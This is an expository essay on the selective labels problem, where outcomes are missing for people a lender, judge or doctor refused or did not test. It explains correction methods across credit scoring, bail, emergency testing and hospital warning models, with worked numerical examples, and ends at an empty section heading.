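In 1979 the economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for selection that depends on unrecorded information. Suppose *y* is the share of a loan that an applicant would pay back, which equals *xβ* + *e*. Here *x* stands for the recorded details, *β* for their effects and *e* for everything else. The lender accepts the applicant if *zγ* + *u* is positive, where *z* contains the recorded influences on acceptance, *γ* their effects and *u* the unrecorded reasons. If *e* and *u* follow a joint normal distribution and *u* has a standard deviation of one, the average among accepted applicants is

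E[*y* | accepted] = *xβ* + *ρσ* × *λ*(*zγ*), where *λ*(*c*) = φ(*c*) / Φ(*c*).

The correlation between *e* and *u* is *ρ*, and *σ* is the standard deviation of *e*. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions, so Φ(*zγ*) is the applicant's chance of acceptance. The ratio *λ* is 0.20 when that chance is 90%, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. It rises as acceptance becomes less likely because an applicant whose recorded details looked weak but who still got the loan probably had unrecorded strengths. An analyst first estimates everyone's chance of acceptance, then calculates *λ* and adds it as a variable in the repayment model.

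The method works well only if something affects acceptance but does not directly affect repayment. Suppose a branch accepts 90% of a certain kind of applicant early in the month but only 50% at the end, when its lending budget runs low. The early borrowers pay back 80% of their loans on average and the late ones 86%. If the same kinds of people apply throughout the month, the difference must come from stricter selection on unrecorded information. The 6-point gap corresponds to a difference of 0.6 in *λ*, so *ρσ* is 10 points. Average repayment across all these applicants would therefore be 80 − 10 × 0.2 = 78%, and the tenth that the branch refused early in the month would have paid back about 60%.

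If people who apply late in the month tend to be short of money, timing also affects repayment and the calculation gives the wrong answer. The analyst can't check whether it does using only the outcomes of accepted borrowers. Without any variable like timing, *λ* depends on the same details that predict repayment. The analyst can then separate selection from repayment only through the exact shape of *λ*'s curve, which follows from the assumed normal distribution and is close to a straight line over much of its range. Small departures from that assumption can change the answer considerably.

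For Monedo, the best version of Heckman's method brought the default rate among accepted applicants to 23.8%, compared with 23.9% when refused applicants were ignored. A version designed for yes-or-no outcomes raised it to 30.2%. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute these poor results partly to Monedo's automated approvals, which left little room for unrecorded reasons to affect decisions. In their simulations, Heckman's method beat the staged labelling method only when more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions had been overridden because of hidden information.

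### Lending to people who would have been refused

If a lender approves some applicants at random, it gets real repayment outcomes for people it would otherwise have refused, and it needs no theory about why it would have refused them. Such data are rare because the lender has to lend to high-risk applicants to collect them, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out.

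Karlan and Zinman designed a limited version of this experiment, which a South African lender ran in 2004, and analysed it in *Expanding Credit Access* (2008). The lender's managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Over two months at eight branches, staff approved 1,405 new applicants under the usual rules. They sorted the rest into 705 clearly unsuitable cases, such as suspected frauds, and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected marginal applicants for approval, with a probability of 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse ones. It selected 325 and left 462 refused.

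Staff still made the final decision, and because their pay depended partly on loan performance, they approved only 53% of the 325. Most of the resulting 172 loans ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of them in full, compared with 76.4% of the loans that staff had approved under the usual rules. A conservative estimate put the profit at $32 per marginal loan, less than on an ordinary loan but enough to satisfy the managers. The lender could make money at this repayment rate because a borrower who paid on schedule repaid the loan plus 47% within four months.

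The managers therefore had good reason to think the old cutoff too strict, but with only 172 loans, the margin of error on the 71.5% is about plus or minus 7 points. The figure also covers only the applicants whom staff considered the best of the marginal group, so it probably overstates how well the other 47% would have repaid. It gives no information about the 705 whom the computer could never select. The lender merged with a bank before it could use the results, so nobody learned whether a looser cutoff would have worked as a permanent policy.

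### The price of a test

A lender with thinner margins has more to lose. Suppose a repaid loan earns 100 and a default loses 600. If a share *p* of borrowers repays, the average result per loan is

100*p* − 600 × (1 − *p*) = 700*p* − 600,

which is zero when *p* is 600/700, or 85.7%. Now suppose the lender refuses a group because its scorecard estimates that only 80% would repay. If it lends to 200 members of the group and the estimate is right, it loses 40 per loan on average, or 8,000 in total. If 90% actually repay, it earns 30 per loan, or 6,000 from the test itself, and can go on earning 30 from each later borrower.

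With 200 loans, the lender can tell these two cases apart fairly reliably. It should keep lending if at least 172 borrowers repay, which puts the observed rate above break-even. Under this rule, the lender has about a 2% chance of wrongly continuing if the true rate is 80%, and about a 3% chance of wrongly stopping if it is 90%. Rates closer to break-even are harder to distinguish, but mistakes about them cost less per loan.

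Suppose the lender thinks there is a 25% chance that the true rate is 90% and a 75% chance that it is 80%. The expected cost of the test is then

200 × (0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 30) = 4,500.

In return, the lender has a 25% chance of earning 30 from every later applicant in the group, an expected gain of 7.50 per applicant. The test therefore pays for itself if more than 600 people from the group will apply later, or about 670 after allowing for misleading results. With loans a quarter of the size, the lender would lose 2,000 instead of 8,000 if 80% of borrowers repaid. But the result would apply to full-sized loans only if people repaid small and full-sized loans equally well.

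### Lending while still learning

A lender doesn't have to commit to 200 loans in advance. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* considers a lender that decides on one applicant at a time from a single group and updates its estimate after each outcome. If we divide all amounts by 700, a repaid loan is worth 1 − *c* and a default −*c*, where *c* is the break-even rate. When the estimated repayment rate is *p̂*, the value of lending to the next applicant is

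*p̂* − *c* + *γ* × [*p̂* × *V*(after a repayment) + (1 − *p̂*) × *V*(after a default)].

The first two terms give the expected gain or loss on this loan. *V* is the value of deciding optimally from then on with the updated estimate, and *γ* is a discount factor slightly below one, so later applicants count for less. The lender should accept whenever the total is positive. It can therefore lend at an expected loss if what it learns may be worth more later.

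The best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, until the lender's cutoff approaches the true break-even rate. Suppose the lender's belief about a group is equivalent to having seen four repayments out of five. The expected repayment rate of 80% is below break-even, but there is a 46% chance that the true rate is above it. If each applicant counts 1% less than the one before, the lender should lend, even though it expects to lose 40 on the first loan. After 400 repayments out of 500, the average is the same, but the chance that the group is profitable is below one in a thousand, so the lender should refuse.

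Once this lender refuses a group, it never lends to that group again, because its estimate can no longer change. The estimate also froze in the calendar example, but here the freeze results from the best available policy. On average, the lender does better by accepting a small risk of abandoning a good group than by testing indefinitely. If the lender instead cares about its long-run average result and doesn't discount the future, the paper proves that the best policies always keep some chance of accepting, whatever the estimate. This is because a temporary loss disappears in an average over unlimited time.

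*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to several kinds of applicant by applying the rule to each separately, with its own discount factor. This rule disadvantages small groups. Suppose the group with four repayments out of five makes up only 1% of applicants. At the same discount rate, all its future members together count for about as much as one applicant today. Even perfect knowledge of the group's repayment rate would be worth only about 25 to the lender, less than the 40 it expects to lose on the first loan. The lender's best policy is therefore to refuse the group from the start, despite a 46% chance that lending to it would be profitable.

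Random approval protects small groups slowly. If a group makes up 1% of refused applicants and the lender approves 1% of refusals at random, it will approve on average one member of the group for every 10,000 applicants it would otherwise refuse. Chien and colleagues also tested *recourse*, in which the lender tells refused applicants what to change to qualify. In one simulation, the system approved none of the excluded group's applications without a safeguard, 14.6% with random approval of 1% of refusals, 41.6% with recourse and 53.0% with both. With representative initial data, it would have approved 58.6%.

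The higher approval rates with recourse partly reflect the assumption that every refused applicant makes the suggested changes. Recourse works best if the changes improve people's ability to repay, as paying off debt might. If they affect only the score, applicants learn to look creditworthy without becoming more likely to repay. Recourse alone also excludes people who can't make a large enough change. The model's AUC on unbiased data was slightly lower with recourse (0.727) than with random approval (0.738).

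### Applicants who respond to the model

So far we have treated the refused group's repayment rate as fixed, but people may change their finances or their applications once they learn what a lender rewards. Earlier theory showed that repeated retraining can still settle on a stable model if people respond mildly enough and the lender sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this guarantee fails when the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts.

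Their counterexample works even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the model. Every applicant would repay, but 90% have a feature with the value −1 and 10% have the value +1. The lender multiplies this feature by a weight, which can't be negative, and accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, retraining would set the weight to zero and it would accept all applicants. But if it starts with any positive weight, it accepts only the 10% and sees only their outcomes. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum, and the lender keeps refusing the other 90%. The example is deliberately crude, but it shows that retraining can settle on a very bad rule even when every loan is repaid.

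Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender give each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and train against the least favourable value in that range. They prove a limit on how far one round of this training can depart from training with complete outcomes. The limit shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the ranges. In a simulated lending problem, the method's results were close to those of retraining with complete outcomes. Without other knowledge, however, the range runs from 0 to 1. To narrow it, they propose using outcomes from people whom earlier models accepted, which assumes that repayment probabilities don't change too sharply from one model to the next.

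### Fairness over time

A lender that checks its fairness only among accepted applicants can miss unfairness toward those it refused. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay, and the lender accepts 80 of them from the first group and 40 from the second. The true gap in acceptance rates among people who would repay is 40 percentage points. Among accepted applicants, however, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups by definition, so the measured gap is zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal results among accepted applicants don't guarantee equal results overall for this measure or two others.

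If the lender fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, errors in those predictions can create a false gap between groups or hide a real one. Suppose 70% of each group would repay. The lender refuses 60% of the first group and underestimates repayment among those refused by 20 points, while its predictions for the second group are right. The first group's estimated repayment rate is then 0.6 × 20 = 12 points too low, at 58% instead of 70%. The lender might treat this difference as real and use it to justify refusing more people from the first group.

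For this measure, the true gap is at most 10 points if the measured gap is at most 5 and the prediction errors, each multiplied by its group's refusal rate, differ by at most 5. The second condition depends on outcomes the lender hasn't seen, so the researchers estimate these errors from past borrowers, giving more weight to those who resemble the people now refused. This requires earlier policies to have given such people some chance of acceptance, so the researchers' algorithm encourages exploration. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair and performed about as well as a system that knew every outcome.

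### Who bears the risk of exploration

Random approval can harm borrowers as well as the lender. Of 200 borrowers from a group in which 80% repay, 40 will default and may damage their credit records. Chien and colleagues add that applicants may take an offer as a sign that the lender thinks they can afford the loan. The danger is greatest if the lender favours applicants with the lowest scores, which can correct a badly mistaken model faster but gives more loans to people the lender expects to default. Two people with identical applications may also receive different answers, and the lender can't point to any difference between them to explain the refusal.

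Refusing applicants under an untested rule also does harm, although no default appears in the lender's records. If 90% of the group would have repaid, 180 of every 200 people the lender refuses miss out on a loan they would have repaid. They also miss the chance to build a credit history, which makes the next refusal more likely. Chien and colleagues report that this problem affects about 26 million people in the United States.

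The South African experiment gives some evidence on how these harms compare. Six to twelve months later, applicants the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it had not selected, and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in their household. Two years later, they were about 7 points more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no worse. Their mental health may have suffered, mainly through stress. The working paper found this effect among women, but J-PAL's later summary, *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, reports no significant effects on women, and more stress but fewer symptoms of depression among men.

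Karlan and Zinman conclude that the loans helped people on balance, despite the very high interest rate. This answers the objection for marginal applicants in one market, but not for people with much weaker applications, whom the experiment excluded. It also leaves open the question of consent, because the applicants didn't know that chance played a part in the decision. In the experiment's favour, the computer gave some people a second chance and didn't take a loan away from anyone who qualified under the usual rules.

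## Bail and emergency testing, where decision-makers differ

A lender can approve a few applicants at random from those it would normally refuse, to learn whether they would repay. Judges can't release defendants at random, nor can doctors decide at random whom to test for a heart attack. But courts and hospitals employ many people who decide similar cases differently, and defendants and patients seldom choose which of them they see. Researchers can use those differences in place of an experiment.

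Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, and the court finds out only if the judge releases the defendant. The judge also sees things that aren't in the file, such as the defendant's manner and clothes. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem with gang tattoos in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Suppose judges always jail young defendants who have one, and the file never mentions tattoos. Outcomes are then missing not at random. A model learns about young defendants only from those without tattoos, so it underestimates the risk of releasing those who have them.

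### Shrinking a lenient judge's list

Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and proposed *contraction*, a method for comparing a model with human judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done.

Suppose a lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them missed court. A stricter judge with a similar caseload released 700 of 1,000, and 90 missed court. An analyst uses the model to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and removes the 200 riskiest, as if the judge had jailed them too. If 70 of those 200 missed court, then 65 of the remaining 700 did. The model's selection therefore has 25 fewer missed court dates than the stricter judge's at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only recorded outcomes.

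The two caseloads must be comparable. If the lenient judge mostly saw shoplifters, the shortened list would look good whatever the model did. The method also needs a judge who released more people than the policy under test would. It can't assess a policy of releasing 95%, because that would mean freeing at least 50 of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. For the same reason, it can't assess a model that would free some of those 100 and jail other people instead.

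Contraction therefore tests a combination of judge and model. The lenient judge chose the first 100 people to jail, perhaps because of something the judge noticed in the courtroom, and the model chose only the next 200. A judge who was unusually good at spotting risky defendants in person would make the model look better than it is.

The model usually learns only from released defendants, which may make it less accurate. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a less accurate model would only do worse in such a comparison, so analysts would understate the possible gains.

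### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict who would fail to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

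These judges may have known the risk and thought jail too harsh. To find out, the researchers compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to how lenient their judge was. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, the next fifth 76.3%, and the strictest fifth 60.6%.

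If judges ranked defendants as the model did, all the additional people the second group jailed would have come from the riskiest 12%. Only about a third did. The second group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Using the model's ranking, judges could have achieved the same reduction by jailing 2.8 points more, or a 20.1% reduction with the full 6.6.

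The researchers also checked whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at judging defendants' risk. They trained a model only on defendants whom those judges had released, then used it to predict outcomes for defendants whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been especially good at screening out risky people, the predicted risk would have been too low, but on average the predictions matched the actual outcomes.

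Contraction can only simulate jailing more people. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants to estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, and they used the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. In the 2018 journal version, they estimate that the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Both estimates assume that judges always follow the model's recommendations.

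The filled-in outcomes could be too optimistic, as in the tattoo example. The working paper therefore repeated the calculation assuming that everyone the most lenient judges would jail would miss court. The gains shrank to about 14% fewer missed court dates or 19% fewer people in jail. Some gains remained because most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes were therefore on record.

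To test whether the information only judges had improved their decisions, the researchers trained a second model to predict those decisions from the file, then released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This model made better decisions than the judges, even though it had no data on defendants' faces or clothes. What the judges noticed in the courtroom seems to have added more noise than insight. If so, the missing outcomes in New York are closer to missing at random than the tattoo example suggests. That finding may not hold elsewhere, and a few hidden facts could still matter a great deal in individual cases.

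### What differences between judges can reveal

An *instrumental variable* changes a decision but affects the outcome only through that decision. In the lending example, the instrument was the branch's monthly budget. The assignment of a judge is a more convincing instrument because defendants don't choose it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formally treats judge assignment as an instrument. Assignment must be independent of the unrecorded facts about defendants, and judges must decide differently even when the recorded facts are the same.

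With such an instrument, a researcher can estimate how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released. If cases are randomly assigned, the share of defendants who miss court under a judge who releases everyone would be the average for all defendants. No judge does this, so the researcher extrapolates from real judges. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and 10%, 11% and 12% of those released miss court. A straight line through these figures reaches 13% at full release. With 1,000 defendants, the most lenient judge would see 130 miss court if all were released. The 900 actually released account for 108, so 22 of the 100 in jail would have missed court and 78 would have returned.

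*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* uses differences between judges to estimate average risk in this way, so it can compare how judges treat white and Black defendants who pose the same risk. The estimates depend on how the pattern continues beyond the most lenient judge. If the true figure at full release were 15% instead of 13%, 42 of the 100 people in jail would have missed court, nearly twice as many.

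Judges may differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example from negligence cases, in which 600 of every 1,000 people before each judge were negligent. The judge who holds the most people liable, 590, is wrong about only 20 of them. The judge who holds the fewest liable, 510, is wrong about 180. The first judge finds more people liable overall but fewer of the innocent. A researcher can't see this from the totals alone, and will draw false conclusions by assuming that the first judge ranks people the same way as the second and just applies a lower threshold.

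### Which patients get tested for a heart attack

Emergency doctors face a similar decision when a patient arrives with chest pain or shortness of breath. The definitive tests are expensive and can be invasive, so doctors order them only for some patients.

The resulting *verification bias* can make a preliminary test look much better or worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the preliminary test flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors order the definitive test for everyone flagged but only for a random tenth of the others. They therefore confirm the 80 flagged cases and 2 of the 20 that the preliminary test missed. Among patients who received the definitive test, the preliminary test seems to have caught 98% of cases, but it actually caught 80%. It also seems to have cleared only 81 of 171 healthy patients, or 47%, but it actually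 cleared 90% of all healthy patients.

An analyst can correct both figures by counting each unflagged patient who had the definitive test as ten patients. This works because doctors chose those patients at random. If they had chosen the ones who looked unwell, the correction would fail because the two missed cases would no longer represent 20.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk of a heart attack and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't match the predicted risk. A mismatch could mean that the doctor was wrong or knew something the algorithm didn't, so they checked what happened to the patients afterwards. An untested patient can still have a heart attack that shows up in later records, whereas a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date.

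Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested some patients at predictably low risk, who didn't benefit, and failed to test others at predictably high risk. Financial incentives can't easily explain both errors, since a payment for each test would encourage more testing overall. The researchers suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain.

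To check these results, they compared shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. Suppose one shift tests 20% of high-risk patients and another tests 40%, and the same kinds of patients arrive during both. If 12 in 100 high-risk patients later suffer a serious heart problem after the first shift and 9 in 100 after the second, the additional tests probably led to treatment that helped. If low-risk patients do equally well after both shifts, their additional tests achieved little. The actual comparison confirmed both over-testing and under-testing. It assumes that busy or short-staffed shifts don't also give worse care in other ways, which would also affect outcomes.

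### How a low score can delay the test

Giving doctors a risk score can make missed diagnoses harder to correct. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who doesn't suspect sepsis doesn't order a blood test for lactate, which helps to detect it. The scoring algorithm then has no worrying result to use and may report a low risk. This reassures the doctor, who waits longer to order the test that could have shown the score was wrong.

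Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock", which arises because a missing test predicts good health in old records. Among the emergency patients they used for training, 51% of those without sepsis never had a lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. One published algorithm replaced every missing lactate result with −9,999 because this improved its accuracy. But a missing test mostly reflects the doctor's own lack of suspicion, so it's least useful for a patient whose illness the doctor has overlooked.

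Prasad and colleagues present the deadlock as a risk but didn't measure how often it occurs. They cite a review of 107 prediction algorithms, none of which accounted for doctors choosing whom to test. Their alternative model uses only data that nearly every patient's record contains on arrival, such as age, blood pressure and temperature. It reached an AUC of 0.77 on patients it hadn't trained on. Adding a simple measure of other serious illnesses and three yes-or-no questions for staff to answer raised the AUC to 0.83.

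Both versions can warn of sepsis before anyone suspects it, but they are less accurate than the best published results, some of which exceed 0.93. At a threshold suitable for screening, the version with questions caught an average of 79% of sepsis cases across four hospitals and correctly cleared 67% of other patients. It would therefore raise a false alarm for about a third of patients without sepsis, and it would also add work for staff.

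### When the input doesn't show the disease

More data from tested patients may not help if the model's input contains no sign of the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some heart attacks produce a clear pattern on an ECG, but unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart, may produce none.

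When doctors choose which patients to test, a model trained on the results can learn to rank patients in the wrong order. If doctors tested at random, the model would only be poor at predicting disease that doesn't show on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal-looking ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 patients have a disease that doesn't show on the ECG, and another 200 in the abnormal group have a disease that does. Doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs, whether or not they are ill. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors go by symptoms and test 90% of the ill but only 5% of the healthy.

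| | Normal-looking ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, out of all patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Ill, out of tested patients | 90 of 135 (67%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Ill, out of untested patients | 10 of 865 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of higher risk. This holds for those patients, because doctors tested people with normal ECGs only when something else was alarming, but among untested patients a normal ECG is a sign of lower risk.

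The paper finds this pattern in data from an American emergency department. The researchers adapted three existing ECG models to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass, using only data from patients who had undergone catheterisation, a procedure for examining the heart's arteries. Among these patients, the models' AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits by patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and compared the scores with serious heart problems in the next 30 days. The AUC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

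They then trained models for separate diseases on patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had had their arteries examined. The model for blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, reached an AUC of 0.709 among the untested American patients. The model for unstable angina reached only 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest angina scores, 34.3% had a serious heart problem within 30 days, compared with 5.7% among the tenth with the highest scores. A model that combined the different diseases reached 0.517, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

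Later heart problems are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, since a missed case may cause no further trouble and some problems have other causes. Doctors may also leave very frail patients untested, which would add high-risk people to the untested group for a different reason. The researchers excluded patients with certain existing conditions, which reduces this concern but may not remove it. The contrast between the separate disease models still fits their explanation well, because all the models were applied to the same untested patients.

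In the paper's simulations, weighting tested patients to match the ECGs of untested ones didn't prevent the reversal, because the two groups differed in symptoms even when their ECGs were alike. Weights that also used the symptoms behind the doctors' decisions prevented it, but a hospital can calculate those weights only if it records the symptoms. Otherwise, developers can train the model on a narrower disease that shows on the ECG and use other tests for the rest.

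### Best and worst cases

When decision-makers differ too little to be useful, or an organisation has only ever used one rule, an analyst can still calculate the best and worst possible results. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 miss court. A model would jail 30 of those 700, including 20 who missed court, and release 30 whom the judge jailed. The 670 people whom both would release account for 50 missed dates. The 30 whom only the model would release could add anywhere from none to 30, so the model's total would be between 50 and 80, which could be better or worse than the judge's 70.

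No one-for-one exchange can pass this test on one judge's records alone, because in the worst case every newly released person misses court. Records from a more lenient judge can settle the matter. Suppose the 30 come from a group of 100 people with identical files. The first judge released the other 70, and 5 missed court. The lenient judge saw 100 similar people and released 94, of whom 8 missed court. If all 100 had been released, between 8 and 14 would have missed court, depending on the 6 who stayed in jail. Subtracting the first judge's 5 means that between 3 and 9 of the 30 would have missed court. The model's total is now between 53 and 59, so it would do better than the first judge, apart from chance differences between the caseloads.

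A stricter decision-maker can provide information that the most lenient one doesn't. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that combines two sets of decisions. Suppose an AI system would accept 100 loan applicants. A careful group of loan officers approves 60 of them, of whom 58 repay and 2 default. A permissive group, given 100 similar applicants, approves 70, of whom 50 repay and 20 default. The permissive group's results show that at least 20 of the 100 would default, and the careful group's show that at least 58 would repay, so the number of defaults is between 20 and 42. The permissive group's results alone would give a range of 20 to 50, and the careful group's alone 2 to 42.

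Even wide ranges can sometimes justify a change. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* examines whether an organisation could replace its current algorithm with one that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' approval rates are. Approval rates don't depend on the missing outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain. The paper tests whether any possible set of missing outcomes would place the current algorithm among the best available. If none would, it constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups whatever those outcomes are.

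A regulator could use such a result without knowing why each outcome was missing. But the current algorithm may pass the test and still be poor, because passing requires only one possible set of outcomes in its favour. Choosing between the remaining algorithms then takes more data or stronger assumptions.

### Using medical knowledge

Doctors often know roughly how common a disease is, even if they don't know which untested patients have it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, use this as a *prevalence constraint*, which requires a model's predictions to average out to the known rate. They studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the rate for all the women at 2%,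 using national statistics. The rate among untested women must then be about

(2% − 0.51 × 3%) / 0.49 ≈ 1%.

This gives the average risk but not each woman's. To estimate individual risk, Balachandar and colleagues also modelled how women came to be tested. They assumed that the chance of a test rises with a woman's risk, including signs of risk that the data don't record, and that other factors, such as age-based screening policies, can also affect it. An *expertise constraint* rules out some other factors. For example, two women with the same risk but different heights should be equally likely to get a test.

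A special case of the model is equivalent to Heckman's correction, whose results depend heavily on the distribution assumed for the unrecorded influences. Fixing one quantity from outside knowledge makes the estimates of the others more precise on average, provided that knowledge is correct.

Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that breast cancer risk first rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical evidence. Doctors in Britain rarely test women under 50, so the youngest women with a mammogram tended to have some special reason for concern. The model applied their high risk to untested women of the same age. The constraint ruled out such high risks for the many untested young women, and the estimated risk then rose with age.

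Some of the untested women came back for a later visit, which allowed a partial check. By then, 4.1% of women in the highest fifth of predicted risk had received a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. This is useful evidence, although women who return may differ from those who don't.

The method is sensitive to the outside figure. If the true rate among all these women were 1.6% instead of 2%, the same calculation would give a rate of about 0.14% among untested women, a seventh of the first estimate. National statistics may not match a group of volunteers that closely. Balachandar and colleagues' model can also accept an approximate rate, which makes its estimates less precise but better reflects the uncertainty.

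### When experts agree

Contraction depends on disagreement between decision-makers, so it can't help with cases that they all decide the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If they are, no judge's records show what these defendants would do if released, and weighting methods have no overlap to use.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' shared judgment in place of missing outcomes. They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The county's records show whether a child was later placed outside the home only for calls that staff investigated. The researchers trained one model to predict the staff's decisions. When it predicted less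 than a 5% chance that a call would be investigated, they recorded the outcome as "no placement" and added the call to the training data for a second model, which predicted placements.

This changed little on the real calls, because staff consistently dismissed only a small number. The researchers then altered the data so that staff dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls misjudged many of the dismissed ones, while the model trained with added outcomes learned to rate them as low risk. Tests on investigated calls alone didn't reveal the difference. The experiment shows that the method can pass on experts' knowledge to a model, but it doesn't show that real experts are right when they agree.

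If experts share a mistake, the method adds it to the training data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's findings suggest how this could happen in an emergency department. If doctors consistently overlook heart attacks in patients without chest pain, almost none of those patients get tested. The method would record the untested patients as healthy, and the model would learn to predict a low risk for similar patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A hospital could look for it by checking whether patients whom its doctors agreed not to test went on to have heart attacks.

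## Hospital warnings that change the outcome they predict

Some hospital models warn doctors about patients who are likely to get worse. Unlike a refused borrower, a patient who triggers a warning usually has a recorded outcome. But the warning may have led doctors to treat the patient, and the treatment may have changed that outcome.

Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*. Each patient has two: *Y*⁽⁰⁾ is what would happen without the extra treatment, and *Y*⁽¹⁾ is what would happen with it. Let *W* be 1 if the model triggers treatment and 0 if it doesn't. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, write the outcome that the hospital observes as

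*Y* = *Y*⁽⁰⁾ × (1 − *W*) + *Y*⁽¹⁾ × *W*.

Doctors want to know who will do badly without extra help, so the model should predict *Y*⁽⁰⁾, the outcome without that help. For patients who triggered a warning, however, the hospital records *Y*⁽¹⁾, the outcome with it. The extra help is a form of pre-emption because it keeps the hospital from observing *Y*⁽⁰⁾ for these patients.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

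Suppose 1,000 similar patients each have a 40% risk of a serious complication if untreated. A model trained on older records estimates this risk correctly. The hospital issues warnings at an estimated risk of 25% or more, so all 1,000 patients trigger one. Doctors treat them, which halves the risk, so 200 have the complication instead of 400.

The hospital then retrains the model on these outcomes. The new model estimates a 20% risk for similar patients, which is below the threshold, so the warnings stop. Doctors no longer give the extra treatment, and 400 of the next 1,000 patients have the complication. The 20% estimate was correct for patients who got the extra treatment after a warning, but the hospital used it to decide who needed a warning.

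If the hospital retrains again using only the latest group, the estimate returns to 40% and the warnings resume. The number of complications then alternates between 200 and 400. Keeping the older data merely delays the problem. If the groups are equal in size, the average risk in the combined data falls to 24% after four groups of treated patients, and the warnings stop.

Retraining can also settle on a score between a patient's treated and untreated risks. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat patients with higher scores more intensively, the model can settle on a score of 30%, because that score leads to a moderate treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The model looks perfectly accurate, but the patient's risk is three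 times what it would be with full treatment.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the effects of retraining with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. HealthDay (2023) reports that a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classifies. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid describes how one model can also distort the data for another. For example, a warning about kidney injury may lead to treatment that prevents deaths, which changes the records used to train a mortality model.

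### Predictions that fulfil themselves

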